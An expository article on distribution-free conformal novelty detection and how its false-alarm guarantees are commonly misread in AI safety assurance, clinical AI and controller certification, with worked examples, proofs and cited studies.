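# Misreadings of distribution-free novelty guarantees in AI safety assurance

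## What a distribution-free novelty guarantee states

A novelty monitor is a rule that checks each input to an AI system and is meant to raise an alarm when the input is unlike those the designers prepared the system for. An image classifier that can label images only as cats or dogs has no correct label for an airplane, so an alarm is more useful than a confident "dog". Similar rules are used outside AI. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists fraud, disease outbreaks and fatal machine errors among the things that novelties often turn out to be.

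An input is normal if it comes from the same distribution as the reference data and novel if it comes from any other distribution, whether or not it does harm. What counts as novel therefore depends on the reference data chosen before any mathematics begins. Wu and colleagues give the example of a payment that is common in general but highly unusual for one group of users.

Safety assurance is the work of arguing that a system is safe enough to deploy, and people who do it would like to attach an error rate to a novelty monitor. Most monitors produce a number without an error rate, and an engineer picks a cut-off by intuition or by eye. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point out that this leaves open how often the chosen cut-off will flag normal inputs by mistake. Conformal methods, whose mathematical framework Vladimir Vovk and colleagues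 introduced in a 2005 book, give a proven answer. It is distribution-free, meaning that it holds whatever the shape of the data distribution, but it is narrower than it sounds. Dieuleveut and Zaffran (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Uncertainty Quantification*, gave as one reason for their tutorial that the strengths and limitations of these methods are "sometimes misunderstood".

### Building the monitor

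The engineer splits a set of normal examples in two and uses the first part to train a score s, which gives every input a number, higher for more unusual inputs. Almost any score can serve. One popular score measures how far an input's features, as a neural network computes them, lie from the features of the training classes. Another measures the network's lack of confidence in its top label. The second part is the calibration set, which contains n examples not used in training. The engineer computes the trained score for each of these examples and stores the n results.

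When a new input x arrives, the monitor computes s(x) and counts how many of the stored scores are at least as high. That count gives the conformal p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few calibration examples looked as unusual as x. The engineer fixes a level α in advance, say 0.05, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever p(x) ≤ α. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives unusual inputs small scores instead of large ones, so its formula counts the calibration scores at or below s(x), but the alarm rule is the same. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, defines the same p-value and describes the cut-off as the user's allowable false-alarm probability.

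The guarantee is that if x is a normal input, p(x) ≤ α with probability at most α.

### Why it holds

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) informally defines a sequence of random quantities as exchangeable when it is "equally likely to appear in any order". Formally, every reshuffling of the sequence has the same joint distribution as the original. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but independence isn't required. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a pair of zeros and ones in which (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 3/8, while (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8. The two values are dependent because they tend to differ, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. For a monitor, exchangeability means that a new normal input can be treated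 as one more calibration example that happened to arrive last.

The new input and the n calibration examples form a pool of n + 1. Each member's rank is the number of members, itself included, whose scores are at least as high as its own. The p-value of the new input is its rank divided by n + 1. The "1 +" in the formula is there because the new input is included in its own rank.

Let m be the largest whole number that does not exceed α(n + 1). The alarm sounds exactly when the new input has rank m or less. At most m members of the pool can have such a rank. To see why, suppose k members do, and take the lowest-scoring of them. All k have scores at least as high as its score, so its rank is at least k. Its rank is also at most m, so k ≤ m. Under exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 members, so the chance that it is one of those k, and the alarm sounds, is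 at most m/(n + 1), which is at most α.

This argument also holds when scores are tied. If there are no ties, exactly m members have rank m or less, and the false-alarm probability is exactly m/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues reach the same result with a longer proof that treats the check as a permutation test, which compares the data in their actual order with the same data in every other order.

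With n = 99 and α = 0.05, n + 1 is 100 and m is 5. The alarm sounds if at most 4 of the 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, since four such scores give p = 5/100 and five give 6/100. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest calibration score, which an input's score must exceed. If there are no ties, a normal input's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it is in the top five with probability 5%.

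The added 1 is needed to keep the probability of a false alarm at or below 5%. Without it, the alarm would sound even when five of 100 calibration scores were at least as high as the new input's, and a normal input would set it off with probability 6/101, or about 5.9%.

### What the 5% is an average of

Statisticians call this guarantee marginal because its probability averages over two random draws, the calibration set and the new normal input. If someone repeatedly drew 99 fresh calibration examples, set the threshold from them and tested one new normal input, the alarm would sound in about 5 out of 100 trials. The training data and the score stay the same across trials.

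In practice, an operator uses one calibration set for thousands of inputs, and the false-alarm rate for that particular set may be above or below 5%. This is why Bates and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding "on average for different researchers". The rate is also an average over inputs, so a detector that raises no false alarms on nine tenths of normal inputs but flags half of the remaining tenth still has a 5% rate.

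A distribution-free guarantee assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it still requires the calibration examples and the new input to be exchangeable together, given whatever data trained the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough for the training examples, the calibration examples and the new input to form one exchangeable sequence. An engineer can break the condition by calibrating on the same examples that trained the score. The score has adapted to those examples and will tend to rate them as more typical than fresh normal inputs, so the threshold comes out too low and the false alarm rate exceeds α. The condition can also fail because of how the data arise. Hennhöfer and colleagues point to measurements over time, where each observation depends on earlier ones, and to spatial data, where location carries information.

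### What is valuable in it

Within those terms the theorem is strong, and people who criticise its misuse should say so.

The guarantee holds for any score s, even a neural network that nobody understands, because the proof uses nothing about how s works. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that the quality of the score affects how many anomalies a monitor finds but not whether its p-values are valid. Even a score that assigned every input a random number would have a valid 5% false-alarm rate. Because any score will do, an engineer can take a model that someone else trained and deployed and calibrate it on held-out normal examples. Hennhöfer and colleagues' Python package, nonconform, has a mode for this.

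A distribution-free novelty guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the data. Much of classical statistics assumes a bell curve or another known family of distributions. Nonparametric statistics drops that assumption but commonly assumes that the distribution is smooth, while conformal methods make neither assumption.

The guarantee holds in full for any number of calibration examples, including 99, rather than as an approximation that improves with more data. But a monitor with too few examples may be useless for detecting novelty, because the smallest p-value it can produce is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. With 18 examples that is 1/19, or about 0.053, so a monitor set to α = 0.05 satisfies its false-alarm bound but can never raise an alarm.

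### The one cell with a bound

Any input is either normal or novel, and the monitor either sounds or does not. That makes four outcomes.

| | Alarm | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | False alarm: **probability at most α** | Correct silence |
| Novel input | Detection: no bound | Miss: no bound |

The theorem guarantees that a normal input sets off an alarm with probability at most α (the top-left cell), so it sets off no alarm with probability at least 1 − α (the top-right cell). The theorem gives no bounds for novel inputs (the bottom row), because no step of the proof involves them.

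Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that many scores measure something other than novelty, such as whether a classifier is unsure of its label or whether its internal features look atypical. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard feature-distance score separated the dogs from the familiar classes barely better than chance, yet a conformal threshold on that score would have been as valid as one on any other score.

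### The share of alarms that are false

The table also helps show that the 5% is a share of normal inputs, not of alarms. The theorem concerns the top row, and specifically the fraction of all normal inputs that set off an alarm. An operator responding to an alarm wants to know the fraction of all alarms, in the left-hand column, that come from normal inputs. The two fractions can be very different. Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, 10 of them novel, and the monitor catches all 10. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it also flags about 500 of the 9,990 normal inputs, so about 98% of its alarms are false even though the theorem still holds.

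For the left-hand column statisticians use the false discovery rate: the expected share of normal inputs among those flagged in a batch. If R is the set of flagged inputs, then

false discovery rate = expected value of [number of normal inputs in R / max(1, size of R)]

The usual way to keep the false discovery rate below a target α is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of N inputs from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/N, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Conformal p-values in a batch all depend on the same calibration set, but Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still controls the rate under this kind of dependence. It can work well. Hennhöfer and colleagues ran it with a target of 20% on a public dataset of space-shuttle sensor readings, using 1,000 calibration examples. Of the inputs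 it flagged, 18% were normal, and it found 99% of the anomalies.

That second figure was measured on one dataset, and the definition does not guarantee it. The max(1, …) in the denominator makes the ratio 0/1 when R is empty, so a monitor that flags nothing has a false discovery rate of zero and satisfies any bound on it.

Such a monitor can arise unintentionally. With 99 calibration examples, a batch of 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and the procedure accepts a p-value of 0.01 only once k reaches 100. If the batch contains 50 novelties that all score above the whole calibration set, around ten normal inputs will typically share their p-value by chance. That total of about 60 is less than 100, so the procedure flags nothing and misses all 50 novelties, even though its error bound holds.

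### Novel and dangerous

The rows of the table sort inputs by where they come from, but safety depends on what the system does with them. An input is dangerous if it would lead the system to cause harm, which can happen with familiar inputs and need not happen with novel ones.

An input can be novel and harmless. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened images from a standard dataset of small photographs. Their classifier still recognized one picture of a cat at the strongest brightening they show. A monitor that flagged this image would correctly detect novelty but discard a correct classification.

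An input can also be both dangerous and normal. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, use the example of a delivery drone, for which failing to detect a pedestrian could be disastrous. They note that a model can do badly on rare inputs even when deployment inputs follow the same distribution as the training data, because a finite training set contains so few of them. A pedestrian in an uncommon posture, on the same streets that supplied the training images, is by definition a normal input. A novelty monitor is correct not to flag it, but the drone may still hit the pedestrian.

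Guérin and colleagues measured this second gap. Since they knew which of their test images were novel, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector, with no false alarms or misses, and calculate what share of the classifier's errors it would have stopped. In the 18 experiments where the novel images showed objects outside the classifier's list of labels, the median share was below 93%. In most of those experiments, more than 7% of the errors occurred on familiar-looking images that a perfect detector lets through. The share was lower still when the novel images were distorted or deliberately manipulated versions of ordinary ones. These were small image classifiers of their day, and the percentages would differ for current systems, but even a perfect novelty detector would still not stop the mistakes a system makes on normal inputs. A wrong label also does not necessarily cause harm, which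 is why Sinha and colleagues argue that engineers should judge a robot's competence as a whole rather than its model in isolation.

### Three misreadings

A valid guarantee can still mislead people to whom nobody has explained what it means in operation, as *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns about clinicians and regulators. With novelty monitors it tends to go wrong in one of these ways:

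1. People read an average rate as the reliability of the monitor on the one input in front of them, much as, according to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), they mistake the average guarantee of conformal prediction for a statement about a specific prediction.
2. They read a bound on false alarms as a bound on misses, as though a monitor that seldom flags normal inputs must seldom overlook novel or dangerous ones.
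3. They take exchangeability for granted once the system is in use, although conformal guarantees, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) cautions, need not survive a shift in the distribution of inputs.

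## Medical AI: an average rate read as reliability for one patient

Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2023) argued in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient*, a commentary published in *Nature Medicine* in December 2023, that so little AI reaches clinical practice partly because developers tune their models for accuracy across a whole population. A patient who asks "Are you sure?" wants to know about their own case, which an average doesn't describe. Banerji and colleagues proposed conformal prediction as the remedy.

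Banerji and colleagues give the example of a patient with a headache. An ordinary model outputs the most likely diagnosis, perhaps migraine. With conformal prediction, it outputs a shortlist, which statisticians call a prediction set. The set contains every diagnosis whose score, given this patient's data, is below a threshold set using calibration patients with known diagnoses. Coverage is the proportion of cases in which the set contains the true diagnosis, and the clinician can choose the target, say 95%. Banerji and colleagues wrote that the method turns a heuristic, population-level notion of uncertainty into "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual".

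The computer scientist Jessica Hullman put this misreading first in a list of four misconceptions in her June 2024 blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*. She accepted the aim but objected that the 95% is an average, and that nobody can guarantee it for each patient without making assumptions about the data distribution. Relaxed versions exist, she wrote, but "no truly personalized quantification of uncertainty". In a reply to a reader, she explained that people are confused because the method uses a patient's own data to build the set, which they take to mean that the coverage probability holds for that patient.

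The shortlist is specific to the patient, but the 95% is the procedure's average success rate across patients. Banerji and colleagues also described the method as comparing a new case with similar cases whose outcomes are known. In the standard version, though, the comparison group is the entire calibration set, whether or not those cases resemble the patient's. Their sentence about the shortlist containing "the patient's true diagnosis" is correct if it means a patient chosen at random, but the phrase "for each individual" is harder to defend.

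*Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), a later and longer article whose co-authors include all four people who wrote the commentary, describes the guarantee correctly. It states that prediction sets are specific to each individual while the guarantee "is only marginal", and that coverage can fall below the target for some kinds of patient and exceed it for others. The individual reading still appears in a later study of skin lesions, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, where one sentence correctly calls the guarantee marginal and the next credits the method with an uncertainty bound "for each individual".

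### Why a guarantee for every patient is out of reach

The mathematical limit behind Hullman's objection is the subject of work by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Suppose that n past patients and one new patient are independent draws from the same distribution P. Each has features X, such as age and symptoms, and a numerical outcome Y, such as the fall in blood pressure after taking a drug. A method uses the past patients to build a set C(X) of plausible outcomes for the new one. Marginal coverage is the condition

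P(Y is in C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution P.

Conditional coverage is the condition

P(Y is in C(X) | X = x) ≥ 1 − α, for every distribution P and almost every x.

A doctor whose forecasts have 95% marginal coverage could be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the forecasts for older patients are right often enough to keep the average at 95%. Conditional coverage rules this out by requiring 95% coverage at every set of patient features. But Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that a distribution-free method with conditional coverage must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every set of features that has zero probability on its own. With continuous features, this applies to almost every patient, so the doctor could end up telling patients that their blood pressure might change by any amount.

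Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. The engineer can meet this crudely by asking for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. Failures then affect at most a share αδ of all patients, so even if they all fall in one group of share δ, that group's failure rate is at most α. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this means replacing 95% sets with 99.5% sets, which are usually much wider.

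The main theorem is that no distribution-free method can do essentially better, provided that no single value of X has positive probability. Let L(a) be the smallest average length that someone who knew P could achieve with marginal coverage a. Then

expected length of C(X) ≥ the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of [(1 − α)/(1 − cα)] × L(1 − cαδ).

At c = 1, the right-hand side is the length of the crude solution. Smaller values of c correspond to a variant that gives a few randomly chosen patients an empty set and the rest even wider sets.

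The proof works because a finite sample cannot rule out that the unlucky patients form a recognizable group. Let B be any collection of patients, defined by features and outcomes together, whose share is at least δ, such as those whose blood pressure responded most strangely. Suppose the whole population were an enormous list of patients drawn from P. No two people on the list have identical features, so features alone determine who is in B, and a method that covers every group defined by features must cover B too. But n + 1 draws from so long a list almost never repeat anyone, which makes them practically indistinguishable from draws from P, so the method must also cover B when the data come from P. It therefore has to include even the strangest outcomes with probability 1 − α, and only very wide sets do that.

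### From prediction sets to alarms

Hullman and Barber's group were writing about prediction sets. Applying an average rate to one patient is even less tenable with a novelty monitor. A doctor who has a patient's features still doesn't know the outcome, so "95% for this patient" is at least a meaningful quantity. A monitor's alarm depends only on the input's score and the threshold. Once the engineer has fixed the threshold, a given scan either always sets off the alarm or never does, so its false-alarm probability is 1 or 0. The 5% can only be a rate over a group of inputs. A monitor that kept the false-alarm probability at or below 5% for each normal input could not flag any of them.

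The result for the weaker demand also applies here, and its proof is much shorter. Suppose someone wants a false-alarm rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of normal inputs, and that, as before, no single input has positive probability. If the monitor flags a share δ or more of normal inputs, the flagged inputs form a group with a false-alarm rate of 100%. If it flags a smaller share f, adding unflagged inputs to the flagged ones can produce a group of share exactly δ with a rate of f/δ, so f can be at most αδ. Keeping the rate to 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of normal inputs would therefore require an overall rate of at most 0.5%, and the higher threshold would let more novel inputs through.

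A monitor with a guaranteed 5% false-alarm rate across all normal patients can have a much higher rate for some of them. Suppose the rate is 3% for 95% of normal patients and 43% for the other 5%. The overall rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 43% = 5%, which meets the guarantee. Among 10,000 normal patients, the monitor raises 285 false alarms in the larger group of 9,500 and 215 in the smaller group of 500. A doctor who tells someone in the smaller group that the monitor "is wrong about patients like you one time in twenty" understates the false-alarm rate by a factor of more than eight.

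In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained classifiers on a public collection of skin images covering seven conditions and calibrated prediction sets on 500 of the images. Overall coverage met its target, but coverage was above the target for common moles and below it for melanoma and the five other conditions, which is the reverse of what a clinic would want.

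The clearest measurement for novelty scores comes from particle physics. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) divided events into six bins by one measured quantity. Conformal p-values for normal events should average about 0.5. With a single calibration set for all events, the average ran from 0.66 in the lowest bin to 0.33 in the highest, so normal events in the highest bin systematically looked more unusual than they were.

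### What one alarm tells the doctor

Even in a population without such groups, a doctor can misread a single p-value. The p-value measures how rarely a normal scan would look as unusual as this one, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that the scan is normal. To estimate that chance, the doctor also needs to know how common novel scans are and how often they look this unusual.

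Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and the monitor detects 60% of novel inputs and flags 5% of normal ones. For 100,000 inputs the counts are:

| | Alarm | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Normal | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,055 | 94,945 | 100,000 |

Only 60 of the 5,055 alarms, about 1.2%, come from novel inputs, far below the 95% that a careless reader might infer from "p ≤ 0.05". An alarm still raises the chance of novelty about twelvefold, from 0.1%, so it may well justify a second look.

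The absence of an alarm is easier to misread than an alarm. Of the 94,945 inputs that pass without an alarm, 40 are novel, or about 0.04%. A hospital could truthfully report that more than 99.9% of the cases its monitor passed were normal, although the monitor missed 40% of the novel ones. A monitor that never raised an alarm would pass every input, and 99.9% of those would be normal. The figure is high because novel inputs are rare, and nobody can infer the miss rate from it. The 60% detection rate in this example is an assumption.

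*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026), which describes a system for finding unusual objects in astronomical spectra, explains its p-values carefully. It says that a p-value of 0.04 means only 4% of the normal calibration spectra in the same predicted class are at least as anomalous as the new spectrum. A radiology department could use the same wording for scans.

Controlling the false discovery rate brings the monitor closer to what the doctor wants, but that rate is still an average over a batch. Suppose a procedure with a 10% target flags 100 scans. Eighty have extreme scores and are all novel. The other 20 barely pass the threshold, and half of them are normal. Ten of the 100 flags are false, which meets the target, but a patient whose scan is among those 20 has a 50% chance of a false flag. The rate also averages over calibration sets and batches, and Bates and colleagues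 call this control "relatively weak". *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) improves on this by giving upper bounds on the proportion of false flags that actually occurs in a batch, instead of its expected value, but these bounds don't identify which flags are false.

The doctor wants to know the local false discovery rate, which *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* (2022) defines as the probability that an input is normal given its observed values. Estimating it requires a model in which normal and novel inputs are mixed in some proportion, each with its own distribution. A distribution-free method does not make these assumptions.

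### Guarantees for groups

Conformal methods can offer something better than a population average, and Hullman lists the belief that they can't as her fourth misconception. She objected to skeptical papers that judge every conformal method by the simplest one, and warned against "blanket statements that write off entire classes of approaches". She had made a similar point in February 2024 in *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, which responded to the computer scientist Ben Recht's argument that marginal guarantees are often not very useful. She agreed with much of his criticism but replied that he seemed to overlook methods that calibrate by class or achieve relaxed conditional coverage.

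The simplest of these is Mondrian calibration. The engineer divides inputs into groups in advance, for example by age band, and computes each new input's p-value only from calibration examples in its own group. The ranking argument for the ordinary p-value then holds within each group, so each group's false-alarm rate is at most α. In the physics study, calibrating each bin separately brought the average p-value to 0.5 in all six bins. In the example of the group with a 43% false-alarm rate, separate thresholds would lower that rate to 5%, but the group's higher threshold would also make novel inputs from those patients harder to detect.

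The method needs a lot of data. A group needs at least 19 calibration examples before a monitor set to 5% can raise any alarm in it. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so a hospital that wanted a guarantee for every combination would need at least 19,456 normal patients, even if they were spread evenly across the groups. Mehrtens and colleagues raise this difficulty for rare conditions, and add that a hospital with so much data might do better to use it to improve the classifier. In their abstract, they call conformal predictions "not reliable for subsets of the data", which is the sort of blanket statement Hullman had in mind, but they do acknowledge the group-based solutions in the body of the paper.

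Barber and colleagues constructed a method that also handles overlapping groups. For each patient, it looks at every sufficiently large group on a chosen list to which the patient belongs and uses the most cautious of their thresholds. The list could contain every set of patients within some distance of a given patient, which comes closer to what people mean by "patients like me". Whether the resulting sets are narrow enough to be useful depends on how finely the groups can divide the population. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension measures this as the largest number of points that the groups can split in every possible way. For groups defined by distance, with d features, it is d + 1. If the dimension is far below δn/log²(n), the sets are nearly as narrow as the best of their kind. If it is 2n + 2 or more for almost any choice of points, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee requires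 sets as wide as those needed to cover every group of share δ. The method is therefore promising for a handful of clinical measurements from thousands of patients, but not for raw scans with millions of pixels, unless someone first reduces them to a few features.

A guarantee for groups still holds only on average within each group. ASTRANet was calibrated by predicted class with its threshold set at 5%, yet the false-alarm rate was nearer 25% among normal spectra with high anomaly scores. Some of this gap is inevitable, because only high scores trigger alarms. But the average can hide a similar gap across any division of the inputs that the engineer did not calibrate for.

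### Looking for the groups that fare badly

Nobody can guarantee coverage for every individual, but researchers can test for violations. The usual test splits patients into groups and compares each group's coverage with the target. This requires many patients per group and a good guess at which groups to compare. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) instead use test cases with known outcomes to train a classifier that predicts, from a patient's features, whether the prediction set contains the true outcome. If coverage were 90% for everyone, no classifier could beat a constant forecast of 90%. If a classifier does beat it on cases it was not trained on, that is evidence that coverage varies between patients.

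With a suitable measure of error, the size of the improvement also estimates the average distance between each individual's coverage and the target. Braun and colleagues checked this on artificial data with eight features, only one of which mattered. The true average distance was 9.8 percentage points, and their method estimated 9.1 with 1,500 test cases. The usual comparison by groups gave 1.6 points, almost the same as the 1.4 it gave for sets with the correct coverage for every individual. Another test, which searches for the slice of the population with the worst coverage, indicated a serious violation for both kinds of sets.

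The diagnostic cannot certify that no violation exists. A weak classifier will miss a pattern that a stronger one would find, so apart from sampling error the estimate can only be too low. On eight real datasets, even the best classifier recovered, on average, about 73% of the largest value that any method found, and simple grouping recovered 34%. An average distance can also look reassuring when a small group is faring very badly. For the monitor with rates of 3% and 43%, the average distance is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 38 = 3.8 points. The trained classifier can help locate such a group because it estimates coverage for each patient.

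To apply the test to a novelty monitor, an auditor should limit the classifier's input to attributes such as age, hospital or scanner model, and train it to predict which known-normal scans the monitor flags. A classifier given the whole scan can learn to reproduce the monitor's own rule, and will report a violation even when the monitor works as intended, because each scan's false-alarm rate is 0 or 1. With the limited input, an auditor could find the 43% group. The audit uses only normal scans, so it doesn't measure how many novel ones the monitor misses, in that group or any other.

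## Safety certification from one calibration set

Calibrating by group makes the guarantee an average over inputs within each group, but it is still an average over calibration sets. An assurance case is a documented argument that one particular system is safe enough to use, and the developer of that system usually has one calibration set.

Suppose a developer has 19 calibration scores and sets the alarm to sound only above the highest. Averaged over developers, the false-alarm rate is 1/20, or 5%. For one developer, the actual rate is the share of normal inputs that score above that developer's own highest calibration score. It exceeds 5% exactly when none of the 19 scores fell in the top 5% of normal scores, which happens with probability 0.95^19, or about 38%. It exceeds 10% with probability 0.9^19, or about 13.5%. So if 100 developers follow the same correct instructions, about 38 of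 them will have a higher false-alarm rate than advertised, including 13 or 14 with more than double the advertised rate. The median rate is 3.6%, but the minority with high rates brings the average up to 5%.

The rate in this example follows a Beta(1, 19) distribution. More generally, if scores have no ties, the actual rate follows a Beta(m, n + 1 − m) distribution, where n is the number of calibration scores and m is α(n + 1) rounded down. Bates and colleagues, who credit this result to Vovk, note that the spread relative to the target shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(αn). Low targets therefore need more data. With 1,600 calibration examples, a rate above 12% is very unlikely when the target is 10%, but a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible when the target is 1%.

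### One calibration, many patients

Klaus-Rudolf Kladny and colleagues measured this spread on medical images in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. They trained a classifier on 10,000 image patches of stained colon tissue to identify nine tissue types. They then divided some of the remaining images among many small calibration sets, used each set to build prediction sets with a 90% coverage target, and measured coverage on separate images. Average coverage exceeded 90%, as the theory requires, but 19% of the 10-image calibration sets gave coverage below 85%. Shortfalls of that size disappeared only when the calibration sets reached 200 images.

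The Beta distribution predicts this result whatever the tissue or neural network. With 10 examples and a 10% error level, m is 1, and coverage falls below 85% with probability 0.85^10, or about 20%. That probability is 11% with 50 examples and under 2% with 200. A better classifier would produce smaller prediction sets, but coverage would vary just as much.

Kladny and colleagues argue that the marginal guarantee effectively assumes frequent recalibration on fresh data, whereas a hospital would calibrate once and then use the model on many patients. They worry that people told the guarantee holds for any calibration set size will conclude that size doesn't matter. Blain, Thirion and Neuvial (2025) observe more generally, in *False Coverage Proportion Control for Conformal Prediction*, that the share of prediction sets that miss the truth can fluctuate strongly around its guaranteed average.

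### A guarantee for the set in hand

In a calibration-conditional guarantee, the developer chooses a maximum false-alarm rate α and a confidence level 1 − δ. The method must then produce a monitor whose actual false-alarm rate is at most α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the calibration set.

The simplest way to achieve this is to raise the threshold. Suppose the alarm sounds above the r-th highest of n calibration scores. The actual false-alarm rate exceeds α exactly when fewer than r of those scores fall in the top α of normal scores, so the developer picks the largest r that keeps the probability of this at or below δ. With α and δ both at 5%, even r = 1 requires at least 59 calibration scores, because 0.95^n first drops below 0.05 at n = 59, whereas the marginal guarantee requires only 19. With 100 scores, the threshold rises from the fifth-highest score to the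 second-highest, and with 1,000, from the 50th-highest to the 39th-highest.

This works for one level α chosen in advance. Bates and colleagues construct p-values that are valid at all levels simultaneously, so a developer can choose the level later or pass the p-values to another procedure. If scores have no ties, the actual false-alarm rates for thresholds at the highest score, the second-highest and so on behave like n random numbers between 0 and 1, sorted from smallest to largest. Bates and colleagues calculate limits b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sorted number is at or below its limit. They replace the ordinary p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. In one version, with 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046.

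Larger p-values mean fewer alarms, including fewer correct ones. Bates and colleagues measured this loss on public datasets, with a target false discovery rate of 20% and many random splits of the data to represent different developers. The last two columns give the rate that 90% of these simulated developers did not exceed.

| Dataset | Novelties found, ordinary p-values | Novelties found, adjusted p-values | False discovery rate, 90th percentile, ordinary | False discovery rate, 90th percentile, adjusted |
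|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle sensors | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| Credit card fraud | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |

The adjustment removes almost no detections on the shuttle data, where the score separates novelties well, but it removes more than three quarters of them on the digits. A safety engineer who adopts the stronger guarantee may therefore get a monitor that misses more novelties.

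### Pooling p-values

Sharing one calibration set causes a further problem when an operator tests whether a batch of inputs contains anything novel. A common tool is Fisher's test, which sums −2 log p over the batch and raises an alarm if the total is too large. Its usual cut-off assumes that the p-values are independent.

Conformal p-values are not independent. If the calibration scores happen to be low, every input in the batch will look a little too unusual. The correlation between the p-values of two normal inputs is only 1/(n + 2), but over a large batch the small shared errors add up. Bates and colleagues proved that if the batch is γ times as large as the calibration set, and both are large, a test designed to have a 5% error rate will raise a false alarm with probability close to

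P(Z > 1.645 / √(1 + γ)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. For a batch three times the size of the calibration set, this is 20.5%. For ever larger batches it approaches 50%.

Those figures are still averages over calibration sets. With γ = 3, the unluckiest tenth of developers would have an error rate of about 72% or more. Bates and colleagues give a corrected cut-off that restores the 5% average. Their adjusted p-values also make the test valid for most individual developers.

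### Certifying a controller

The calibration-conditional guarantee can itself be misread, and the clearest dispute about it comes from control engineering. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend conformal methods as a lightweight source of safety guarantees for autonomous systems. Control engineers often want to certify that a controller's probability of failure is below some limit. In *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue that three papers wrongly derived such certificates from conformal prediction.

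One of the three papers is Lin and Bansal's *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023). Their running example has three cars that must avoid colliding. A neural network learns a controller and marks out a region of starting states from which the controller should keep the cars apart. Lin and Bansal check the region by simulating random starting states from it and counting the collisions. In one case they found 731 collisions in 3,684,118 simulations, and concluded with 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region was safe. A 2024 paper on black-box systems by Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal builds on this method. In the remaining paper, *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023), Vincent, Feldman and Schwager bound the failure probability of simulated robots.

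Coppola and Mazo make their case with an example with only two calibration trials. Each trial fails with unknown probability b. A failure has score 1 and a success has score 0. Each possible outcome of a third trial gets the usual conformal p-value, with n = 2. The prediction set contains every outcome whose p-value exceeds a level chosen in advance, here 2/3.

| Calibration trials | Probability | p-value of failure | p-value of success | Prediction set |
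|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | (1 − b)² | 1/3 | 1 | success |
| One failure | 2b(1 − b) | 2/3 | 1 | success |
| Two failures | b² | 1 | 1 | success or failure |

Vovk's calibration-conditional theorem applies to this procedure. For any error rate E fixed in advance, the two calibration trials have a probability of at least E² of producing a prediction set that contains the third outcome with probability at least 1 − E.

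Let E be 0.8 and suppose the controller is terrible, with b = 0.9. According to the theorem, at least 64% of calibration draws should give a set that contains the third outcome at least 20% of the time. The set "success" contains it only 10% of the time, which is too low, while "success or failure" always contains it. Two failures occur with probability 81%, so the theorem holds, but only because most draws produce a prediction that rules nothing out.

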